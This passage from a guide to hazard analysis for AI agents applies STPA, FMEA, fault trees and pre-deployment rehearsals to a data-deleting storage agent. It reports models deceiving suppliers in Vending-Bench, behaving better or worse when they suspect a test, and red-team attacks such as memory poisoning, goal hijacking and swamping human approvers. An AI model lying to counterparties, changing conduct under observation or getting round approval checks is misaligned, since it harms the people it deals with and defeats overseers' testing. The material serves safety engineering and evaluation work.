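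| Too short or too long | Doesn't apply, because the command has no duration | The engineer switches it back on before correcting the rule (H1), or forgets it for months (H2) |

A complete entry has five parts: the controller, the control action, how that action is unsafe, the context and the hazard. "The agent deletes a volume after another program has started using it (H1)" contains all five.

The context has to describe the true state of the world. "The agent deletes a volume that it wrongly believes to be free" is a faulty entry because it includes one explanation for the deletion and so hides the others. An entry also stays in the table when a safeguard exists, such as nightly backups of the deleted data, because the safeguard might fail.

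### From unsafe commands to scenarios

The last stage is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule or received a bad command from another controller. Its process model may also be wrong, because feedback was false, late or missing, or because the controller misread it.

The explanation has to continue until it reaches something a designer can change. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an airliner lands but the brake controller does nothing because its process model still has the aircraft in flight. It has received no touchdown signal because the wheels are sliding on the wet runway instead of spinning. Stopping at "wrong process model" would give a designer little to work with, so the explanation should identify the specific flaw, which is that the touchdown signal depends on the wheels spinning.

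Analysts also look for correct commands that have no effect. The storage agent has a scenario of this kind, in the middle column below.

| Stage | Stale process model | Missing stop command | Only success reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard (H1) | No copy of the payroll is left | No copy of several teams' data is left | No copy of the finance records is left |
| Control loop | Agent and storage | Engineer and running agent | Engineer and scheduler |
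| Control action | The agent deletes a volume after another program has started using it | The engineer switches off the scheduler, but the deletions continue | The engineer leaves the scheduler on while the agent's rule selects data that owners still want |
| Scenario | A backup program puts the payroll on a volume that the agent has already listed as free. Nothing updates the agent's list, so it deletes the volume. | An employee working late sees volumes disappear and calls the engineer. The scheduler only starts runs, and nobody has built a command that ends one in progress. | Each summary lists successful deletions. The owners never see it, so nobody tells the engineer that the rule selects volumes in quarterly use. |

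Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes, such as "sensor failure", instead of scenarios. That would turn the exercise into FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis), which lists the ways each part can fail and so would miss the payroll scenario, where no part fails.

### Three requirements for the storage agent

Each scenario leads to a design requirement:

1. A delete command must have no effect if the volume has changed since the agent listed it.
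2. A person must be able to end a run in progress, and must have time to do so between the agent's choice of a volume and its deletion.
3. The owner of a volume must confirm that its data can go, and the engineer must see unanswered requests as well as completed deletions.

To meet the first requirement, the storage service has to check and delete in one operation. If the harness checks first and deletes a moment later, another program can take the volume in between. Amazon's DynamoDB outage began with a much longer gap of this kind.

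The company could meet the second requirement by having the agent mark volumes for deletion at 2 a.m. and the harness delete them at noon. An engineer who arrives at nine then has three hours to object. But the list of marked volumes is ten hours old by noon, so the delay makes the check in the first requirement even more important.

Only the third requirement would reliably have saved the finance records. Nothing about that volume had changed, and an engineer reading the list would have had no particular reason to stop the run. But a request that gets no reply has to count as refused, so forgotten volumes will pile up and H2 will become more common. Owners who receive dozens of requests may also approve them without reading them. Confirmation is a new control action, so the analyst also has to go through the four ways it could be unsafe.

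### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the 2026 workshop paper, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) looks for missing or conflicting controls in documents that describe how a system is supposed to work. FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) treats work as a set of linked activities and looks for ways that ordinary variation in several of them could combine to cause harm.

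For STECA, the researchers combined AI companies' published safety frameworks and reports with existing laws into one description of a typical company. They recorded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents named no person or team responsible for four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model and reporting incidents to the regulator. They named an officer who could approve a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit, but nobody who could narrow its use. Companies may have such people without saying so, so the researchers present these as gaps in the public record.

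Their STPA diagram had three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. They identified 22 ways in which seven control actions could be unsafe. In the example they discuss most, the oversight team shuts down the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The approval procedure may be slow, or a warning may be stuck in a queue, so the command can come too late even when every person and program works as intended. Companies that publish a figure report that a person reviews a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends, and the storage agent could delete everything on its list in less time.

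In some of the scenarios, the safeguards themselves cause harm. For example, if the storage agent were deleting an old copy before writing a new one, a stop command between the two steps could leave the company with neither. The second requirement therefore needs a rule about where a run may stop.

The FRAM analysis describes how good controls could erode. Over months, a company may allow exceptions to its permissions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and give the same reviewers more code to read. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they weaken every control at once. A new model may also arrive overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. Code written by agents can gradually become the standard for judging later code. Reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code itself.

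The researchers worked only from public documents, which limited their FRAM analysis most, because FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is working against the controls and that technology's performance varies little, though they had to set aside the assumption about technology for an AI agent.

They conclude that evaluating the model alone would not have produced these findings, which is true almost by definition because the findings concern the company around the model. The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same team worked from the same kinds of public documents each time. For example, the team used STPA to identify slow monitoring as a danger and FRAM to trace how a monitor's verdict could arrive after the code was already in use, but neither result independently confirms the other.

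### Other applications to AI

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. The prompts cover the control loop, including the controller's decision rule and process model, the process itself, the devices that carry out commands and return feedback, and the delays between them. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can appear in the diagram both as a controller that makes decisions and as a process that people train and monitor, and the storage agent appears as both.

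They also examine how a control system can degrade gradually until control is lost, and demonstrate the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their framework covers one simple control loop in operation, but does not yet fully cover groups of agents, systems that modify their own training, or controllers that are part human and part AI. The prompts can help an analyst think of possible causes, but not determine how common those causes are.

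Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the resulting scenarios could give risk assessments better inputs than unstructured analysis does.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analyzed a chat assistant that recommends outdoor trails, a product that looks harmless. They used a modified form of STPA in which GPT-4o suggested ideas at each stage and people made the decisions. Starting from 20 groups of stakeholders, they listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. The model could process all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. One hazard they say they would otherwise have missed was that the assistant might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or recommend trails in dangerous conditions.

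The most useful result came from analysing their own remedy, a dashboard they had added to show an operator when the assistant performed badly. Going through the control actions, they noticed that nothing ensured anybody looked at the dashboard, and that an operator who received too many notifications might stop paying attention. They proposed automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the operator. The storage agent's morning summary has the same weakness as the original dashboard.

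Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They had deliberately included minor losses, and they listed 50 hazards, at least five times as many as the handbook recommends. Some would not count as hazards under the handbook's rules, such as "The system lacks a dashboard", which describes a missing control. With 10 to 15 possible remedies per hazard, they would have had 500 to 750 ideas to judge, so they designed controls for only three hazards. Nobody has tested whether the redesigned assistant causes fewer problems, so the example shows that the method generates ideas but not that it makes a product safer.

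### Control paths that nobody drew

According to Leveson and Thomas, the list of four ways a control action can be unsafe is provably complete, but that guarantee covers only the control actions on the diagram. An analyst who mistakes a command for feedback will usually find the same problem in the next stage, as late or missing feedback. If a command isn't on the diagram, the analyst may never consider it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams from the same sources and find different hazards.

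Agents make this problem worse because they can find commands that nobody meant them to have. A diagram based on the PocketOS agent's task would have left out the token that let it delete the production database. In the Hugging Face incident, agents gave each other orders, but a diagram of the intended test would have had no arrows between them.

Analysts can catch some of these paths by drawing what an agent's access allows instead of what its task requires. Every credential the agent can read then adds control actions, and any place where one agent can write and another can read adds a possible arrow between them. Such a diagram would have revealed the PocketOS token. But the diagram soon gets crowded. Ten agents that share a folder have 90 possible one-way links, and 1,200 have more than 1.4 million. At that size, the analyst has to treat the group as one controller and focus on the shared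 folder. Even then, the diagram shows only the access that was known when it was drawn.

### Time, training and help from AI

Even the small diagram in the workshop paper led to about 250 scenarios, or roughly 11 for each unsafe control action. The researchers found these too detailed to be useful and condensed them into 35 general types. Thomas (2020) writes in *Introduction to STPA* that becoming proficient takes training and practice with a qualified instructor. Someone who has only read a summary can analyse a storage agent, but probably shouldn't analyse a power station alone.

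Language models reduce the work, and the workshop researchers relied on them, as did Hong and colleagues. The workshop researchers warn that using these models can skew which scenarios analysts consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. Hong and colleagues worry that developers without safety training will produce a more superficial analysis.

Software that helps with the analysis can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards such as an unlogged call to the language model, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered description that could steer the analysis. An engineer who uses an AI model to examine the storage agent should therefore save the model's prompts and answers, and draw at least one version of the diagram without its help.

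### Does STPA find more than a list of failures?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods, including a variant of FMEA, had found, and many more. The extra causes often involved software or interactions in which nothing had broken. They add that STPA took much less time and money. In some cases, the analysts had not been told about a past accident, and only those using STPA found its cause.

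These last cases are the most persuasive, because an analyst who doesn't know about an accident can't work backwards from it. But the claims come from the people who developed and teach the method, and the handbook gives no figures, referring readers to MIT's own STPA workshops for details. Some of the extra scenarios may also be trivial or impossible, so a longer list of causes isn't necessarily better.

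The studies of AI don't settle the question, because the workshop researchers rejected FMEA in advance for focusing on individual components, and Hong and colleagues used only their modified STPA. In a fair test, separate teams using different methods would analyze the same agent for the same amount of time, and researchers would then count how many of its later failures each team had predicted.

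There is still good theoretical reason to expect STPA to find problems that FMEA misses, such as the payroll scenario, in which nothing breaks down. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that older safety tools are based on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete.

### No probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, which Leveson and Thomas regard as a strength. They argue that people are bad at judging the likelihood of unusual events, and that the usual calculations assume random failures, which software doesn't have. They report that teams on real projects have wrongly dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even though there was a reasonable way for them to occur.

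A company with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, which helps when one scenario could kill somebody and another would only annoy a customer. This ranking doesn't help with the storage agent, because all three scenarios lead to lost data. If the engineer has time to meet only one of the three requirements, the choice depends on how often each scenario is likely to occur and how much data it would destroy.

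## Listing failures and estimating the chance of harm

To choose among the three requirements, the engineer needs a rough estimate of how often each scenario will occur and how much harm it will do. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is the older and more common way to make that estimate. The US military set out the procedure in 1949, and carmakers, hospitals and software companies use versions of it today.

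### Scoring each failure

Analysts go through a system part by part. For each part they write down every way it could fail (its failure modes), the likely causes and the effect on the rest of the system. They then give each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity (*S*), occurrence (*O*) and detection (*D*). A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

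RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and analysts usually deal with the highest numbers first. The table shows this for the storage agent, using invented scores for a time when the company has no backups.

| Part | How it can fail | Effect | *S* | *O* | *D* | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Deletes a volume that somebody needs | The data is gone | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Agent | Leaves an unused volume in place | The company pays for empty space | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
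| Harness | Stops halfway through the list | The rest waits until the next night | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

The first two failures get the same number, although few companies would consider them equally urgent. *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study that used FMEA to make remote exams fairer, defines a severity of 9 as "serious" and a 3 as "slight". These numbers are ranks, so a 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad, and multiplying it by another rank has no clear meaning.

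Suppose that each extra point of severity or occurrence represents a tenfold increase. The deletion then has an expected harm of 10⁹ × 10² = 10¹¹ in arbitrary units, a hundred times that of the unused volume, which is 10³ × 10⁶ = 10⁹. Analysts should add the scores here, which gives 11 and 9 and ranks the two failures correctly.

In 2019 the joint FMEA handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the product of the scores with an "action priority", a rating of how badly a failure needs further measures. Other engineers still rank failures by the product, as *A reliability analysis method for Christmas tree in operating conditions* does for the valve assemblies on oil and gas wells. A company that wants to keep multiplying the scores can avoid the worst of the problem by first looking at every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its other scores.

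### Microsoft's list of agent failures

An analyst who has never seen an agent fail will struggle to fill in the second column of such a table. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a list of agent failures in April 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes the work behind the list as a failure mode and effects analysis of current and expected future agents. Microsoft says the team started with failures it had found in the company's own agents, then had other groups in the company refine the list, and interviewed outside developers.

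The list has 27 failure modes.

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 6, such as an attacker adding a malicious agent to a team | 4, such as an agent putting its objective ahead of people's safety |
| Known from other AI systems | 10, such as an agent having more permissions than its user | 7, such as an agent misreading an instruction |

Each entry has a description and at least one invented scenario. Two of the scenarios could have happened to the storage agent. In one, a database agent has to add new records, runs short of space and deletes all the old ones. In the other, a user discussing a single record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

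Bryan and colleagues describe the effects of failures but don't score them, so a company has to do that itself. That seems right, because deleting a table may do serious harm in one system and little in another. They also say that their list is not exhaustive. It includes failures that an agent inherits from its model only if acting as an agent adds something new to them.

The researchers tested one entry, memory poisoning, on an email assistant that could decide what to remember. A single email contained instructions to forward future messages about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant forwarded four of ten later emails about code. It didn't forward the other six, but only because it hadn't searched its memory before replying. When the researchers instructed it to search its memory first, it forwarded more than 80%. Ten emails are too few for precise percentages, but the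 result shows a weakness of examining a system part by part. An analyst who considered only the instruction to search memory would probably have called it an improvement.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven failure modes that the red team added in June 2026, after a year of testing agents in actual use.

| Added failure mode | What happens |
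|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin or tool description from outside contains instructions that change what the agent does |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task give the agent a different goal |
| Trust escalation between agents | An agent claims permissions it doesn't have, and a coordinating agent accepts the claim |
| Visual attack | An agent that operates a screen reads hidden text or images meant to steer it |
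| Session contamination | Data planted early in a session biases later steps, none of which looks wrong by itself |
| Plugin protocol abuse | An attacker exploits MCP, the standard way of connecting models to tools |
| Disclosure | The agent reveals its tools or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan |

Testers most consistently exploited weaknesses in human approval, a failure the 2025 list already included among those known from other AI systems. They sent people so many requests that people stopped reading them, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. In several tests, the attack needed no human action after somebody had started the agent.

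Microsoft ranks these findings with phrases such as "very high frequency" and gives no counts. The testers were also trying to break in, so their results indicate how easy an attack is but are little help in estimating how often an agent will do damage when no one is attacking it. All seven additions concern attackers, so the older entries on excessive permissions and misread instructions are more useful to a company worried about accidents.

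### Trees of causes and consequences

FMEA normally assumes that one part fails while all the others work. Suppose the company starts backing up its volumes every night. After a wrong deletion, somebody now has to spend an hour restoring data, and an unreadable backup does no harm as long as the original exists. Both failures therefore get a low severity score. If they happen together, the data is lost, but the table has no row for that combination.

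Engineers use fault trees to find such combinations. They start with the loss and work back to what would have to happen for it to occur:

- The company loses data for good if **both** of these happen:
  - The agent deletes a volume that somebody needs. This takes a wrong choice by the agent **and** a permission check that lets the command through.
  - No usable copy exists. This takes an unreadable backup **or** a backup that disappeared with the volume.

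If two events are independent and have chances *p* and *q*, the chance that both happen (an "and") is *pq*. The chance that at least one happens (an "or") is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is close to *p* + *q* when *p* and *q* are both small.

The tree also gives the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the loss, which engineers call minimal cut sets. One such set is a wrong choice, a failed check and an unreadable backup. If the company stores its backups on the volumes they protect, a wrong choice and a failed check are enough. Smaller sets deserve attention first because fewer things have to go wrong.

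An event tree works in the other direction, from a fault to its possible outcomes. Suppose the storage agent now works for a larger company and decides 10,000 times a month whether a volume can be deleted. It wrongly chooses to delete a volume once in 1,000 decisions. The permission check lets one in 10 of these errors through, and one in 20 backups is unusable.

| What happens | Times per month |
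|---|---|
| The agent decides correctly | 9,990 |
| It picks a wrong volume and the check refuses the command | 9 |
| The check lets the deletion through and the backup restores the data | 0.95 |
| The check lets the deletion through and the backup is unusable | 0.05 |

The company can expect 0.05 permanent losses a month, or one every 20 months. If the losses are independent, it has a 45% chance of at least one in a year.

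Two of the outcomes are near misses, which happen often enough for the engineer to count them. If the check refuses 40 wrong deletions in a month instead of about nine, the agent makes more mistakes than the engineer assumed, and the engineer can find that out before the company loses anything.

### A formula for expected loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put the same reasoning into one formula:

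E[Loss] = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*]

*F* is a failure, *H* is harm, *S* is the severity of the harm, and *A* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The first factor is the chance that a decision fails, the second is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level *A*, and the third is the average severity of that harm.

If only harm causes loss, the expected loss is the chance of harm times the average loss when harm occurs. If harm also requires a failure, and automation doesn't affect how often failures occur, the chance of harm is *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*).

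For the storage agent, the first factor is 1/1,000 and the second is 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200. If a permanent loss costs 40,000 euros on average, the expected loss is 20 cents per decision, or 2,000 euros a month. If an engineer reviewed the deletions that got past the check and caught nine in ten of the wrong ones, the expected loss would fall to 200 euros a month without any change to the model. The formula is mainly useful for separating the quality of the model from the quality of everything around it, which Srivastava and Sah think companies neglect.

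Some of their further steps are less convincing, such as setting *A* to the highest of three scores, for who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly people notice a failure. The storage agent decides alone, so its *A* is 1. It would still be 1 if the company held every deletion until noon so that people could object, even though the delay could prevent many losses. Srivastava and Sah accept that other ways of combining the scores may work better.

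They also argue that companies with highly automated systems should shift spending from the model to the safeguards, because *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is high. The formula alone doesn't support this. Reducing the failure rate by a given amount lowers expected harm by that amount times *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*], so reducing failures is worth more when safeguards are weak. The advice can still be right if weak safeguards are cheap to improve.

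Their example is the 45-minute loss at the broker Knight Capital, which they put at $440 million. They assume a 0.9 chance that a failure becomes harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98% per software deployment. Nobody can tell from one loss how likely it was beforehand. The calculation would give 98% even if Knight had installed software a thousand times without trouble. With the regulator's loss figure of over $460 million, it gives a probability above 100%.

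Srivastava and Sah present their work as theory and leave the testing to others. Srivastava (2026) has since relaxed two of the theory's assumptions in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. *R-BED* lets the chance of failure depend on how a company has set the system up. It also separately counts harm that occurs without any failure, whether from misuse or from a system that works as intended. The storage agent would cause harm while working as intended if it correctly deleted data that its owner had given up and a court asked for the data a month later.

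An average can also hide how bad a single loss could be. The company in the example loses nothing in most months and 40,000 euros in a bad one, which averages 2,000 a month. A single volume might hold records the company could not survive without. Srivastava therefore wants at least one "stressed loss" recorded for every severe or irreversible harm. This is the cost of a severe but plausible event, and estimating it doesn't require a probability. He has not tested whether his procedure leads to better decisions.

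### When one cause defeats several safeguards

The figure of 0.05 losses a month assumes that the backups fail independently of the deletions. If the company keeps each backup on the volume it protects, the delete command removes both. Every wrong deletion that passes the check is then permanent:

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 loss a month

That is 20 times as many, with the same model, the same check and backups that were readable until the agent deleted them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. At PocketOS, one command similarly put both the company's data and its recent backups out of reach.

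Agents introduce other common causes of failure that are easy to overlook. An AI model that reviews the agent's deletions may misread the same label the agent misread, especially if both are the same model. The agent and the permission check may both rely on one outdated list of owners. A single credential may let the agent delete both a volume and its copy stored elsewhere.

Srivastava recommends using bounds unless there is evidence that two safeguards fail independently. If they fail with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that both fail lies between these limits:

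max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ *P*(both fail) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

If a check fails 10% of the time and backups fail 5% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.5% if the failures are independent, but it could be between 0 and 5% if they are not. Ten wrong choices a month would then lead to between 0 and 0.5 permanent losses a month on average.

Even the upper limit is only half the true figure for backups on the same volume, because the 5% came from backups of volumes that still existed. Once the agent has deleted a volume, the backup on it is always unusable. The bounds allow for an unknown link between two failure rates, but they can't correct a rate measured under the wrong conditions.

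Adding more safeguards of the same kind helps less than one would expect. Suppose several AI reviewers each miss 10% of wrong deletions. If their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. Now suppose that a tenth of each reviewer's misses are cases that all of them miss, such as a misleading label. Two reviewers then miss about 1.8% and three about 1.1%. Adding more such reviewers cannot bring the rate below 1%, because the shared misses make up 1% of all wrong deletions.

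### What the estimates are good for

The main objection to these methods is fair. A list can't include a failure nobody has imagined, and the numbers assigned to the listed failures are guesses.

Microsoft's experience is some evidence for the first part, since a well-placed team had to add seven failures to a careful list within about a year. Some of the additions weren't oversights, because agents that operate screens were only just coming into use outside research labs when the first list appeared, and goal hijacking is a narrower category of a failure already on it. But Microsoft says that testing also revealed failures it had not anticipated and proved some of its predictions wrong, though it doesn't specify which in the announcement.

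Research in hospitals has found that FMEA has limited validity when people use it on its own. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), two teams at a British hospital each applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics. The researchers compared the results with how staff actually worked, the views of other professionals and the hospital's incident reports. A company can make the last of these comparisons for its agents by checking whether its list of failures included its recent incidents.

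Errors in these guesses multiply. If each of the three rates for the storage agent could be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. The company might lose data anywhere from more than once a month to once in 45 years. The estimate also leaves out the harm from any failures missing from the list.

Comparisons between safeguards hold up much better. Let *N* be the number of decisions, *p* the share that pick a wrong volume, *q* the share of those that pass the check and *u* the share of backups that are unusable. With backups on the same volume the company has *Npq* permanent losses, and with backups elsewhere it has *Npqu*. Moving the backups therefore multiplies the losses by

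*Npqu* / *Npq* = *u*

The guesses about the agent and the check cancel out. If *u* is 1/20, the company could do as well by improving the model only if the new model made a twentieth as many errors. If the engineer was far too optimistic and *u* is really 1/5, the new model would still have to make only a fifth as many.

The engineer can compare the three requirements from the control-loop analysis in the same way. Suppose the agent makes ten wrong choices a month. Eight happen because the 60-day rule selects data that owners still want, one because another program takes over a volume after the agent has listed it, and one for some other reason. If owners would object in three quarters of the first group, asking them prevents six wrong deletions. Refusing to delete volumes that have changed since they were listed prevents one. An engineer who can halt a run might recognise one more bad choice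 in time. Asking the owners ranks first, even if the engineer has overestimated its effect fivefold. The split of eight, one and one is invented, but a company could check its own by reviewing a few dozen past deletions, and results from tests before deployment can replace some of the other guesses.

Guesses this rough can't show which of two safeguards works better when their estimated effects differ only by a factor of two or three. They are also a poor reason to drop a hazard from the list, though the engineer can use them to decide which hazard to work on first.

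The comparison covers only failures that somebody has thought of, but some safeguards also work against unforeseen ones. Requiring that a volume hasn't changed since the agent listed it helps with one known problem, but a backup stored elsewhere, under a credential the agent can't use, restores the data whether the cause was a misread label, an engineer's typo or something nobody listed.

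## Rehearsing runs and choosing checks before deployment

A backup stored elsewhere limits the damage from failures nobody anticipated, but engineers would rather find those failures before the agent works on live data. They can try to imagine the failures in detail, and they can run the agent in a copy of the system, where its mistakes do no harm.

### Explaining a failure before it happens

In a premortem, a team starts a project by assuming it has already failed and explaining why. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, the psychologist Gary Klein (2007) contrasts this with an ordinary critique, where people say what might go wrong. He argues that many people keep their doubts to themselves during planning, and that a premortem makes it safe to voice them.

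For the storage agent, the engineer could invite an accountant and the person who maintains the backup program, then ask everyone, "It is January and the finance team's closing records are gone. What happened?" The accountant knows, and the engineer may not, that the finance machine reads its volume only four times a year. The engineer can then turn every plausible answer into a case to rehearse.

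Klein cites a 1989 study in which imagining that an event had already occurred made people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. *The premortem*, a chapter on the technique, notes that this is his only citation and that the academic literature is thin. Explaining outcomes better also doesn't necessarily prevent failures. A premortem meeting takes so little time that weak evidence is enough to justify holding one, but a team that thinks of no possible failures during it has no reason to feel safe.

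### A simulated year with a vending machine

Nobody can foresee everything an agent might do over thousands of steps. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business, and every model had runs that derailed. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered when they had not arrived. It couldn't stock the machine, emailed warnings that the business was about to fail, declared the business closed, and then complained about fees charged after the closure. The breakdowns did not coincide with the models' context windows filling up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

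Andon Labs has since made the benchmark harder. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can, with its final bank balance as the score. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock and sets prices. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The vending machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

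Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages as of 24 September, rounded here to the nearest $100:

| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

All of these models made a profit, so today's agents can keep a business going for a simulated year. They still earned far less than the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn, an estimate that Andon Labs calculated rather than measured, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage a network of vending machines, four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules. A company rehearsing a storage agent should likewise run a plain script on the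 same nights, because an agent that does no better than the script isn't worth its extra risks.

The balance also doesn't show how an agent earned it. Andon Labs read the emails and reasoning behind the scores and found that all three of the new models it tested had deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. A rehearsal of the storage agent that measured only the space freed would also fail to show how the agent had freed it.

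### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave differently in a rehearsal because it recognises that it is in one. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese-language report on a post by Andon Labs, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from its paper. When a supplier closed, the model suspected a set-up. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices and came 12th. Suspicion may have made it cautious, but the ranking alone can't establish that.

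A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect. It gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut and, in some runs, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and the chart covers only one environment. But if the storage agent changed its behaviour this much, a rehearsal it recognised would show only about a fifth of its usual rate of misconduct.

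A model can also behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described a Fable model that considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed.

Developers can partly measure such awareness. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct a test result for the awareness without that information.

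An engineer can make a rehearsal harder for the agent to recognise by using copies of real volume lists instead of invented ones. It is also worth searching the logs for remarks about tests and comparing the agent's first weeks of live work with its rehearsals.

### Planting faults

In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose in the middle of a run and watch what the agent does. Kraishan's experiment with broken tools was of this kind. The storage agent needs at least these four tests:

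| Planted fault | What the testers do | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | Write data to a volume after the agent has listed it as free | The agent drops the volume, or its delete command has no effect |
| Missing permission | Lock a volume on the agent's list | The agent leaves the volume alone and reports the lock |
| Impossible task | Demand more free space than the unused volumes hold | The agent reports the shortfall |
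| Lost reply | Let a deletion go through but suppress the confirmation | The agent checks what exists before it tries again |

The rehearsal account must have no route to live systems, since agents in several earlier tests reached real organisations when something blocked their task.

Planting a fault reduces the number of rehearsal runs needed. Suppose another program takes over a listed volume on one night in 1,000, and the agent then deletes it anyway 30% of the time. Testers would need about 10,000 ordinary rehearsal nights for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If they cause the takeover themselves, they need only nine runs. To get the chance of this failure per live night, the engineer estimates from real logs how often takeovers occur, then multiplies that rate by the deletion rate (0.001 × 0.3).

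Wang and colleagues recommend assigning the faults at random, keeping some runs fault-free for comparison, and giving all runs the same budget. Otherwise testers can't tell whether the fault caused a failure or the agent would have failed anyway. Wang and colleagues also propose varying the number of steps between when an agent sees a fact and when the agent needs it. For the storage agent, testers could show an owner's label 5 steps before the deletion in some runs and 50 steps before it in others.

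The ICML workshop description *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* calls for failure triggers that are as small as possible and that others can reproduce. A small trigger is easier to rerun after every change and leaves less doubt about what caused the failure.

Other researchers' experiments, summarised by Wang and colleagues, suggest that fault injection will reveal failures. In the UndoBench benchmark, simply retrying after an acknowledgment went missing repeated the outside effect in 53% of trials. Fault injection can also measure how much a safeguard helps. In another benchmark, LIMBO, attaching an idempotence key to every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. In a third study, researchers damaged messages between agents in 29,000 runs. Teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks, while flat teams, in which evidence could take another path, completed 53%.

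### What a clean record proves

The earlier limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* clean reruns also applies to rehearsals, as long as the runs are independent. If an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

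*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 3,900 |
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
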